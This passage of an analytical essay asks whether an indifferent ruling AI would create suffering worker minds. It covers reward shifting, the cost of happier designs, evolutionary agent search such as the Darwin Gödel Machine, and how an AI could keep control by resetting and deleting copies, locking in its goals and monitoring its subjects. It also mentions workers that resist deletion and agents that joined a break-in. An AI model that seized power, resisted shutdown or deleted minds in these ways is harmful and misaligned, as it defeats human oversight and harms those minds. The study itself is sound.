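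A ruling AI would face a similar problem. A worker that learned to trigger its own pleasure signal would stop working, while one with an excessive fear of breaking the equipment would just be careful. The AI might therefore cap its workers' pleasure but not their pain. But it could close loopholes better than evolution could, because it could inspect and repair its workers. Extreme pain would also be a poor choice if it made them panic or freeze.

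### Adding a constant to every reward

Reinforcement learning, the method that Tomasik's paper discusses, trains a program by giving it a number, called a reward, after each action. The program learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one. The value of the program's situation is then

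*V* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where each *r* is the reward it expects at that step.

Suppose that the task never ends and the designer adds a constant *c* to every reward. The value of every situation rises by

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ).

If *c* is 2 and γ is 0.9, every value rises by 20, so the best action in each situation stays the same. For example, suppose a worker can choose between a routine that gives a reward of −1 at every step and one that gives −1.5. The routines are worth −10 and −15, so it chooses the first. After the designer adds 2 to every reward, the routines give +1 and +0.5 and are worth +10 and +5. The worker still chooses the first, although every reward has changed from negative to positive. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice either.

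#### Tasks that can end

Adding a constant *c* to each step's reward can change behaviour if the worker's actions affect when the task ends. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the worker can finish its job in one step and gets nothing afterwards. Finishing at once is worth −1 and never finishing is worth −10, so the worker finishes. If we add 2 to each step's reward, finishing at once is worth +1 and never finishing is worth +10, so the best policy is never to finish. In general, the shift adds *c*(1 − γ^*T*)/(1 − γ) to a run of *T* steps, so longer runs gain more when *c* is positive. The designer can avoid the problem by making every run the same length, or by continuing to add the constant after the job is done.

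A ruling AI might care about this exception because workers that received a positive reward at every step would have a motive to prolong their jobs and resist deletion. The AI might therefore prefer to give them a negative reward at every step. But it could get the same promptness by giving a reward only on completion, because discounting makes that reward worth more the sooner it arrives.

#### Why this leaves the feelings open

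We can't tell from this arithmetic how the worker feels. If it felt good whenever its reward was above zero and bad whenever it was below, the designer could turn misery into happiness just by adding a constant to every reward. That seems too easy, and Tomasik concludes that the sign of the reward can't be what separates pleasure from pain.

Perhaps the worker's feelings depend instead on whether things go better or worse than it expected. Many learning programs calculate this surprise as

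*r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation).

Adding *c* to the reward raises both values by *c*/(1 − γ), so the surprise changes by *c* + γ*c*/(1 − γ) − *c*/(1 − γ), which is zero. On this theory, the worker would have a run of pleasant surprises while it adjusted to the higher rewards, and then feel exactly as it did before.

Tomasik compares a simple learning program to a boulder on a beach, which is a little like a chair and a little like a table but not really either. For a mind that can think about its own experience, he suggests asking whether it would rather be unconscious for a while. The question gives zero welfare a meaning, much as a task that can end does, because the mind compares continuing with stopping. This is probably the best test available, but a ruling AI could make it unreliable by training its workers to say they want to continue.

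### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap?

If the designer can't make a mind happy just by relabelling its rewards, happiness might take extra resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, compared hardware built only to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium") with hardware built only to do the same for pain ("dolorium"). By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient. Both feelings presumably need connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, and those connections should take the same amount of energy for either feeling.

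Shulman thought evidence from animals could mislead us about engineered minds. For people, the pleasure of orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury, since death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it. An engineer who wanted to create intense pleasure wouldn't have to keep that proportion.

A commenter named Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we shouldn't expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. Stimulating nerves in the skin easily produces horrific pain, but neuroscience suggests that pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because the link was useful, and that artificial minds needn't have it. But another commenter argued that if a mind has accurate information and is pleased only when the world is the way it wants, pleasing it takes as much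 effort as rearranging the world. This applies more to workers, which have to respond to the world, than to hedonium. Still, a designer could give workers wants that are easy to satisfy, such as making a little progress every hour.

Knutsson (2017) doubted that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He compared it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. One candidate for a unit is the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a mind can notice. But hardware built to produce as many of these as possible could do so without suffering severely, so we might think the unit misses what we meant to measure. Knutsson also pointed out that even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain took the same resources to run, hardware for pain might take fewer resources to create.

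On some views, positive welfare does not exist. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes an Epicurean position that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, the best life a designer could give a worker would be one without discomfort.

Shulman's symmetry is a reasonable starting guess, though it rests on a lack of known differences, not on measurements. It also matters differently under an indifferent singleton than in the futures he had in mind. He thought even weak benevolence could tip the balance towards happiness, because a civilisation that devoted a small share of its resources to hedonium would create more pleasure than everything else it did. An indifferent singleton would make neither hedonium nor dolorium, since both would take energy it could use for its own goals. Its workers would then account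 for most of the welfare, good or bad, and the relevant question for them is how much output the AI would lose by choosing a happier design.

### What a happier design would cost

Suppose an AI can fill a computer with either of two designs. The first produces 100 units of output and has a welfare of −5. The second produces 98 and has a welfare of +5. An AI that counts only output chooses the first, even though it has no wish to cause suffering.

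If the AI values each unit of welfare at *w* units of output, the first design scores 100 − 5*w* and the second scores 98 + 5*w*, so the AI chooses the second when *w* is above 0.2. In general, *w* has to exceed the output lost divided by the welfare gained. If the Epicurean view is right and the happier design's welfare can be no higher than 0, *w* has to exceed 2/5, or 0.4.

The threshold depends heavily on how productive the happier design is:

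| Output of the design with welfare +5, when the design with −5 produces 100 | Weight on welfare needed to choose the happier design |
|---|---|
| 50 | More than 5 |
| 98 | More than 0.2 |
| 99.9 | More than 0.01 |
| 100 | Anything above zero |
| 101 | None |

Running more minds doesn't change these thresholds, because a trillion copies multiply the lost output and the gained welfare by the same amount. A goal that the AI can fully achieve might change them. If the AI needs only 9,800 units of output, it could run 98 minds of the first design, with a total welfare of −490, or 100 of the second, with a total welfare of +500. The difference to the AI would be the computing needed to run two more minds. If it had idle computers, it would have no reason to prefer either design.

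Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones under some conditions. The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. He expects digital copies of human brains to spend most of their time working and to be generally happy. But Sotala and Gloor point out that his case depends on economic pressure happening to coincide with well-being.

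A third option is a worker that feels nothing. If feelings took computing power and did nothing that an unfelt signal couldn't do, an unfeeling design might produce 101 units, more than either of the others, even with no one trying to prevent suffering. Sotala and Gloor discuss a similar argument by a writer named West, who thinks that people who allow cruelty are mostly "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce meat efficiently, and meat grown from cell cultures could replace them if it became more efficient. Industrial machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. West accepts that efficiency could also lead to more suffering. His examples fit an indifferent AI well, since it would have no attachment to suffering workers once they were outdated.

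Even an AI that cared about welfare might build workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that wants to maximise happiness minus suffering and is in a hurry to colonise space. By one of Bostrom's estimates, each second of delay loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Taking a day to develop a kinder design for its colonising robots would lose about 9 × 10¹⁸, so the AI might launch the robots it already had. Another AI might care about people, or about minds sufficiently like them, but give its own workers no weight, so its concern for humans would not change which design it chose.

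If the happier design is nearly as productive, an AI that cares only slightly about welfare would still choose it. Suppose the gap in output is a thousandth of a unit instead of 2 units. An AI that puts any weight above 0.0001 on welfare would then give every worker a good life. An AI might retain that much concern from its training by people, although later training for output alone could wear it away. With a weight of exactly zero, the AI would choose the more productive design for that extra thousandth of a unit, and every worker would have a welfare of −5.

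## Would building minds by trial and error bring back mass death and suffering?

To choose the more productive of two designs, an AI has to know how productive each one is. Sometimes it could calculate this beforehand, as an engineer calculates the thickness of a beam before building a bridge. This is design by specification. In design by search, the designer makes many variants, tests them and discards most. A potato breeder, for example, grows thousands of seedlings and keeps a handful because nobody can calculate which ones will crop well.

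A ruling AI might know exactly what it wanted from its workers and still need trial and error to find a design that worked. If the designs it tested were minds, the search would create many short lives for each design it kept, much as a fish produces many larvae for each one that reaches adulthood. Engineers already search for better AI agents this way, which gives some idea of how many designs a search might go through.

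### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", an AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of proof and instead made each change and measured the result, because in practice it is rarely possible to prove that a change to an AI will help. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

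Their agents fix software bugs. Each agent consists of a language model that never changes and code that supplies the model's tools and instructions. The system starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model reads the record of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts ten test tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.

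An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of test tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047, so the system is about ten times as likely to pick the better agent. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two have about the same chance.

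The SWE-bench run made one new agent in each of 80 rounds, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on samples of up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that people had checked were solvable. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Keeping weak agents in the archive helped. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored lower than their parents. The SWE-bench score reached only 39.7% when the researchers always bred from the best agent, and 23.0% when they kept only the latest working agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later design that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides the search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, a measure that resembles Harris's lineage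 exponent.

In the original system, people wrote the procedure that proposes improvements, and the agents could not change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agents rewrite that procedure too. Across five runs of 80 rounds each, the median score on a 50-task part of Polyglot rose from 14% to 34%, no better than the original system's 38%. The change helped more outside programming. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score rose from 0 to 71% over 100 rounds, though the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The researchers do not claim to have shown that such improvement speeds itself up.

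### What happened to the discarded agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents (41 of 80) could still edit code, and the system threw away the other 39. By comparison, Ng's hypothetical fish loses 999,998 of her million offspring.

Probably nothing died when the system discarded an agent. All 80 agents ran on the same language model, so discarding one deleted some tools and instructions while the model kept running in the others. The agents in the archive were stored files, not running programs, and the system could start them again whenever it picked them. An animal lineage lasts only while some of its members are alive, but a designer can store a poor variant and return to it fifty rounds later. Deliberate selection on computers therefore doesn't require culling, and on this evidence it works better when the selector deletes less.

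Counting discarded agents also exaggerates their share of the activity. The 39 discarded agents attempted at most ten tasks each, or 390 in total, while the 41 survivors attempted at least 60 each, or 2,460 in total, so the discarded agents did no more than 14% of the testing. By contrast, if the fish offspring that die young live for one day on average and the two that breed live for five years, the short lives make up more than 99% of all the time lived. If welfare adds up over time, as in Ng's definition, the share of time is a better guide than the share of individuals.

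Nobody knows whether present-day agents feel anything, so a discard rate of 48.7% is no evidence of suffering. It does show that a search can still discard many variants even when it has a precise goal and a capable language model proposing the changes. The variants would be separate minds if the search altered the model itself, for example by training it differently each time. Zhang and colleagues leave that extension to future work because training a model takes so much computing power.

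### AlphaEvolve: fewer variants and longer tests

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms. A language model edits some of the better programs found so far, a test supplied by the user scores the results, and the model then edits the promising ones further. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that "mimics natural selection". The process meets Lewontin's three conditions, but a person chooses what counts as success.

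AlphaEvolve's model proposes hundreds or thousands of changes for each task, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

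The programs AlphaEvolve discarded were mostly for arithmetic or scheduling, and few people would worry about their welfare. But the system is useful evidence about how many trials a search needs. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small language models and did no better with larger ones. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models and needs only thousands of samples.

However, the tests became longer. FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. Novikov and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve needs so few samples that it is feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each one. A million tests of 20 minutes add up to about 333,000 hours, and a thousand tests of 100 hours add up to 100,000. At those limits, testing a thousandth as many variants cuts testing time only about threefold. AlphaEvolve can also use specialised chips that do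 far more computing in an hour, so total computing might even rise. If the variants were minds, there would be far fewer of them, each living much longer.

### Which features of the natural precedent return

Surplus births and early death would return if the variants were whole minds. But the surplus need not recur in every generation, as it does in nature, because a designer can copy a worker that has already passed its tests. Suppose a designer tests a million variants for 100 hours each, or about 11,400 years of life in total. If a trillion copies of the winner then work for one year each, the testing accounts for about one part in 90 million of all the time lived. The workers' welfare would matter far more than that of the rejected variants, unless the rejected variants suffered enormously.

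If an AI needed few minds, the search could account for most of the years lived. A hundred caretakers that each run for a century live 10,000 years in total, less than the 11,400 years the search took. The surplus would also keep returning if the AI's needs kept changing, because each new task might need a new search.

Trial and error need not bring back life near subsistence. An AI testing variants of a mind has reason to give each one enough computing power to finish the test, since too little would make the result misleading. Such conditions would return only if the AI wanted to know how its minds behaved under scarcity.

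As under natural selection, feelings would fit whatever decides which variants persist, but here that would be a test score. Trial and error would also produce some half-working minds, a danger that careful specification might avoid. A mind whose pain signal was stuck on might suffer throughout its test before the AI discarded it for low output.

AlphaEvolve can pursue several scores at once, and it can use a language model to reject programs that lack a hard-to-define quality, such as simplicity. A selector could add a welfare score in the same way if it could measure welfare, but one indifferent to welfare would have no reason to. Zhang and colleagues raise the same problem about safety. They warn that if the tests leave out a property people want, the loop could erode that property further over successive generations.

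### Evolution as an experiment

A ruling AI might also run evolution to learn something. Bostrom's term "mind crime" covers experiments on conscious simulated people. Sotala and Gloor extend the idea to natural history, suggesting that an AI that simulated the evolution of life on Earth for scientific information might repeat the suffering of wild animals.

The AI could also use the results to look for the "Great Filter", Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to produce a civilisation that spreads through space. If the filter lies early, for example because nervous systems almost never evolve, the AI has few rivals. If intelligence evolves easily, the AI should either prepare to meet other civilisations or find out what usually destroys them.

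Earth's history is a poor guide to the odds of intelligence evolving, because intelligent observers always find that it evolved on their planet, even if it does so on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ (Shulman and Bostrom 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). Shulman and Bostrom argue that some evidence avoids this problem, such as traits that evolved independently more than once, but that intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve. The AI could also avoid it by simulating evolution from early life, since it would see the runs in which intelligence didn't evolve. To measure odds of one in a thousand, it would need several thousand runs, each with its own animals.

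In this case all four features of the natural precedent could return in full, since hunger, parasites and predators affect which species evolve. The AI would still not need detail that didn't affect the result. It is an open question whether a simulation detailed enough to give the right answer would also be detailed enough for its creatures to suffer.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They started with about 10¹⁹ insects alive today and assumed each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, which is a deliberately high figure. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years in one year would take the computing equivalent of 10³⁴ neurons running at normal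 speed.

The computing power needed then depends on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The table uses their figures for different kinds of model. FLOPS are floating-point operations (simple arithmetic steps) per second.

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS for one neuron | FLOPS for the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
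| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end looks like a mistake, because even their least demanding model requires 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. They assumed tenfold progress every 6.7 years, which would add a factor of about 10¹⁵ over a century. They concluded that a straightforward rerun was far out of reach.

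An AI that controlled a star might well be able to rerun evolution. By the estimate in the previous section, one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If each has about 10¹¹ neurons, like a human brain, that makes 10³⁶ neurons running at normal speed. A rerun in one year needs the equivalent of 10³⁴. If a neuron takes the same computing in both cases, the star could power a hundred reruns at once, or one rerun in less than four days. This leaves out simulating bodies and surroundings, which could take far more computing if the AI insisted on physical accuracy.

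#### Savings that would also spare suffering

An AI that wanted only the intelligent minds at the end could avoid much of this work. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence. Much of its power goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Very deadly environments slow the evolution of intelligence, because an animal that will soon die gains little from being able to learn. An engineer could also give each creature a short reasoning test instead of simulating its whole life, and use an artificial setting unlike the wild.

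Most of these savings would also reduce suffering, since they come from removing disease, lethal defects and deadly surroundings. The AI would make them to save computing power, whether or not it cared about suffering. But an AI that wanted to know how often wild animals evolve into intelligent beings could not remove those things without risking a wrong answer, because they are part of the process it is studying.

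Shulman and Bostrom had no firm basis for estimating the total saving, but wrote that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). The table below assumes that all of the saving came from running fewer neurons for less time. It compares the remaining activity with that of a human brain of 10¹¹ neurons running for 80 years.

| Saving | Neuron-years left | Equivalent activity of human brains |
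|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁴ | About 10²¹ lifetimes |
| Factor of 10⁵ | 10²⁹ | About 10¹⁶ lifetimes |
| Factor of 10¹⁰ | 10²⁴ | About 100 billion lifetimes |
| Factor of 10²⁵ | 10⁹ | Less than four days of one brain |

The figure in the third row is close to the number of people who have ever been born, and the last is trivial. Neurons are only a crude measure of the capacity to suffer, and most of those in the estimate belong to insects, which may feel little or nothing. The range is also too wide to support a confident claim about how much suffering an evolutionary search for intelligence would involve.

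### Would a better designer need fewer trials?

Shulman makes the optimistic case in slides published by MIRI, an AI risk research institute. If evolution could produce a feature, that sets an upper limit on how hard it is to produce. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the difficulty for an intelligent designer should be well below that limit. A ruling AI would presumably understand minds far better than people do, so it might need only a few rough trials, or none.

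The step from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve supports the claim that a better designer needs fewer trials. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better as its language model improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives weaker support. When the original agent made all the changes, 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when improved agents made them. But the share was also 32.5% when agents modified themselves without an archive, so skill at self-modification can't be the whole explanation.

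The claim that trials would also become less detailed is more doubtful, because AlphaEvolve needed few enough samples that it could run longer tests. Ten tasks can be enough to reveal that a coding agent is broken, but an AI choosing a mind to run a distant mine for a century might want to watch it for a long time first.

A very capable designer might try to replace trials with predictions, as an engineer can calculate a beam's strength without building one. But predicting how a mind will behave over a year might require a simulation so detailed that it amounts to running the mind. The designer would then have created the life it meant to avoid creating. Whether prediction could avoid this depends on how far a mind's behaviour follows from simpler facts about its design. A designer that built minds from well-understood parts could test many of the parts separately and would rarely need to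 run a whole mind that it might discard.

Experiments could settle some of this. Researchers could repeat one search with a series of stronger language models and record how many hours the failed variants ran for each successful design. If the optimistic case is right, those hours should fall steeply. A fall in the number of variants alone would not support that case. Researchers could also check how well a ten-task test predicts performance on hundreds of tasks, because designers can keep trials short only if brief tests are reliable. To study simulated evolution, they could model a population with a known history, such as bacteria bred in a laboratory, at several levels of detail. If the coarse models reproduced that history as well as the detailed ones, an AI could learn from simulated evolution without simulating anything close to a living animal.

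## Could a single ruling AI stop its populations from evolving?

Once a ruling AI had found a worker design that suited it, it would want the copies to keep that design. But minds that learn can change, and if a changed mind copied itself without permission, natural selection could restart on the AI's own computers. Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a singleton could prevent this kind of evolution.

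### Bostrom's argument for controlling reproduction

Bostrom asks what we could do if evolution would by default lead somewhere terrible, for example because unconscious minds or joyless workers outcompete everyone else. He claims only that we have no strong reason to think it wouldn't. He calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and spend some of their time on things worth doing for their own sake. If some agents choose to live this way while others put everything into multiplying, those who multiply will come to dominate, even if they start as a small minority.

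Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to keep unwanted variants from arising. Copying errors would be easy to catch, but minds also change when they learn, gain new abilities or exchange parts, and nobody could foresee all the results. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also copy themselves without limit if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

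The other remedy is to change which variants are fit. A singleton could ban the types that threaten to take over, but some of them do useful work, so Bostrom thinks taxes and subsidies would waste less than a ban. Suppose there are equal numbers of unfeeling workers, who produce 1.1 units per round, and feeling workers, who produce 1, and that workers make copies in proportion to the units they end up with. Without a tax, the unfeeling workers take over. If the singleton taxes their output at 4.5% and gives the proceeds to the feeling workers, both kinds end up with 1.05 units and neither displaces the other. Total output is 4.5% lower than it would be if every worker were unfeeling.

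Because of that loss, a local power can't use the remedy for long. If one state has the tax and an equally large neighbour consists only of unfeeling workers, the first grows by a factor of 1.05 per round and the second by 1.1. After about 99 rounds, the first state has 1% of their combined resources. Selection has stopped among the first state's workers but continues between the states. Bostrom adds that a state that foresaw this might drop its policy well before its neighbour overtook it. A singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, so it can bear the loss indefinitely.

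Assadi agrees that a world government could stop unwanted competition but describes two other ways this could happen. Independent powers might police one another, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s by rotating their fishing spots and watching for cheats. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its rivals. Bostrom's claim that only a single ruling power could do this is therefore too strong, although it is hard to see what could work besides these three.

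### What an indifferent singleton would do with the same power

Bostrom wanted a singleton that would protect worthwhile lives. Because it would face no competition, it could sacrifice some output, and he supposed that it would do so for the sake of its inhabitants. An AI indifferent to its inhabitants' welfare would have the same freedom but no reason to use it that way. If it wanted as much output as possible, it would choose the workers that produce 1.1 units, the same ones that competition would favor.

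A ruling AI would still want to control reproduction, because unauthorised copies would use its computers and might become rivals. The remedy that Bostrom dismissed would suit it, because he objected that a static society was undesirable and that removing dangerous individuals would be unethical, and neither objection would matter to an AI that gave welfare no weight. The remaining problem is practical, since many jobs require learning, and a mind that learns can change in other ways too.

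*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how an employer could manage a workforce of emulations, which are software copies of human brains. The employer could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, start a copy whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. If a job required new knowledge, one emulation could learn it and the employer could save that state too. The same method would keep workers loyal. The employer could test the saved version in staged situations, inspect its software, and then run billions of copies, replacing each before experience could change its values. Workers would still learn, but their successors would inherit only what the employer chose to save, which would leave natural selection almost no variation to act on.

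Shulman expected this system to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would consent to deletion for the sake of shared aims. An AI that controlled the computers could delete its workers without their consent.

This method would bring back early death, a feature of the natural precedent, on an enormous scale. If an AI had a billion posts and replaced the mind in each one every hour, it would start and delete about 8.8 trillion copies a year. People disagree about whether that would be bad for the copies. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Welfare, as this reference defines it, depends on how each hour feels. A copy saved at its most productive moment would probably be rested and alert,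 but it might be afraid, since fear can also make people work fast.

### How an AI could keep its own goals fixed

A ruling AI that controls reproduction can keep its populations from changing only while its own goals stay the same. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a report that the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work people can, would make this kind of stability possible. They think detailed goals could be preserved without loss, and that institutions could be built to pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

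Assadi, who draws on their work, explains why an AI's goals could last longer than those of human societies. People die, and their successors often disagree with them. Written records can get lost, and they never capture everything their authors meant. An AI doesn't age and can make exact copies of itself. If its goals drift anyway, it may be able to restore an earlier version of itself.

Storing several copies of the goals protects them against damage. Suppose an AI keeps three copies in different places and compares them at regular intervals. If one copy differs from the other two, the AI rewrites it to match them. Let *p* be the chance that any one copy goes wrong between checks. This majority vote can fail only if at least two copies go wrong in the same interval, which has a probability of

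3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

or roughly 3*p*². If *p* is one in a million, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. Adding copies reduces the risk much further. The last column assumes that the AI checks every hour for a billion years.

| Copies | Chance of failure at each check | Expected failures in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 million |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 26 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00009 |
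| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.0000000003 |

These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance at each check that a single event, such as a faulty software update, corrupts every copy at once. The AI should then expect about 8,800 failures in a billion years, however many copies it keeps. To avoid this, it would have to keep the copies far apart, on different kinds of hardware, and update them at different times.

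An AI's goals may also be hard to store in a separate file. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik points out that human brains are collections of competing impulses whose strengths rise and fall. He quotes Robin Hanson's remark that many parts of a large system end up influencing what it does. An AI could store its whole mind, which would preserve everything that shapes its choices but wouldn't reveal how that mind would behave in untested situations.

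### Could control break down?

#### Workers that drift or rebel

Suppose that each copy works for an hour before deletion and that one in a million becomes disloyal. Among a billion workers, about a thousand would be disloyal at any moment, each with less than an hour to act. Shulman suggests that a government could run one trusted copy to watch every other resident. Under those conditions, occasional disloyalty looks manageable.

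A weakness that all the copies share is more dangerous. If a situation makes the saved mind disloyal, every copy that encounters it will become disloyal, and identical observers might too. The OpenAI agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in show that agents from one developer can misbehave together in large numbers. An AI could reduce this risk by using several kinds of observers, but they might develop separate interests.

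Some jobs also need long-lived minds. If running a distant mine depended on decades of local experience, the AI couldn't put a new mind in charge every hour. Bostrom observes in his later note on singletons that wider use of cryptography might make strong central control harder. Long-lived workers could use it to hide their plans from the ruler, unless the ruler could read those plans from their minds.

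#### Distance between stars

A rebellion ten light years away would have at least twenty years before the ruler's response arrived. Bostrom thinks a singleton could still enforce its laws by giving every colony a basic desire to obey them and create only successors that share this desire. It could demand stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. It could also postpone colonisation until its methods were good enough.

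To keep defections rare, the checks have to improve at least about as fast as the colonies multiply, which seems possible for an AI that is in no hurry. Suppose the AI founds two colonies in the first round and twice as many in each later round. After 30 rounds, it has founded about two billion. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, the expected number of defections is about 2,000. If the risk starts at one in a million and halves with every round, the expected number is 0.00006.

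A few defections might not matter much if loyal colonies had already taken the surrounding space. But at the edge of settlement, defectors could reach new resources first and start the kind of race Hanson described.

#### Successors that the AI misjudges

An AI that improves itself has to judge whether each new version will keep its goals. Tomasik quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that such an AI is almost certain to fail eventually unless it can prove that its changes are correct. If each change carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive a billion changes is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The risk per change must be below about one in 100 billion for the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving that many changes.

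The AI could store its old versions and ask them to approve each new one, but this wouldn't necessarily prevent unwanted changes. If the old versions all shared a flaw in their reasoning, they would all accept the same bad argument for a change. Proof that a new version was acceptable would be safer, but Tomasik doubts that it would be practical. Present-day AI systems are learned networks that people often can't interpret, and a less intelligent system might struggle to verify a more intelligent one.

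A singleton could avoid much of this goal drift by making fewer changes to itself. With no rivals, it could improve itself a thousand more times and then stop. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, they would have a 99.9% chance of surviving. It would give up any gains from further improvements, but for many goals, keeping them intact would matter more to it than pursuing them slightly better. The greatest danger of drift probably comes earlier, while the AI is still changing quickly. Tomasik also expects a great deal of drift before any goals become permanent.

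#### Whether a mind or state can stay unified

In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, the essayist Wolf Tivy argues that a singleton, a single power ruling everything, could not stay unified. He argues that minds and states hold together while they act against outside resistance and become divided again without it, and a singleton would have no outside enemy. He thinks its armies, industries and cities would have different practical interests even if they shared the same ultimate values, and each would seek independence from the others. A ruler that tried to manage everything itself would have the same conflicts within its own mind. Tivy expects any would-be singleton to lose its goals as well as its unity.

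History gives this argument some support. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government that lasted a million years would span only a tiny part of Earth's remaining habitable time. Tomasik adds that totalitarian states have come close to making everyone share the same values, but only briefly.

However, no past ruler could copy, inspect or reset their subjects. A faction grows because its members remember their grievances and recruit others who share their interests. If every official in a department starts each day from the same saved state, it is hard to see how a faction could form. Tomasik thinks permanent conformity is more likely in a digital future, since a ruler might be able to edit rebellious impulses out of its subjects and monitor them easily.

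Tivy's argument is stronger where a ruler needs long-lived, specialised institutions. In his example, a civilisation choosing between artificial industry and self-replicating nanotechnology might have to build both on a large scale before it could compare them. The two would then compete for space and resources, and the minds running each might resist closure. A ruler that kept control of the computers those minds run on could close one anyway, but it would have less control over institutions spread across many stars.

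Tivy also appeals to mathematics. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem implies that such a system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that relied on formal proof would therefore have trouble justifying complete trust in a successor that reasoned by the same rules. Tivy thinks this suggests that stable rational agency is impossible, and he points to the failure of MIRI's long effort to design a provably stable agent.

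The theorems rule out one kind of guarantee, but they don't show that failure is likely. Three stored copies can also fail, but an AI could rely on them if they fail three times in a trillion checks. Engineers prove useful facts about particular programs even though no method works for every program. Löb's theorem can even help AIs cooperate. If two programs each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, the theorem implies that both will cooperate, given enough time to search. MIRI's failure shows that the problem is hard for people, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable AI could do.

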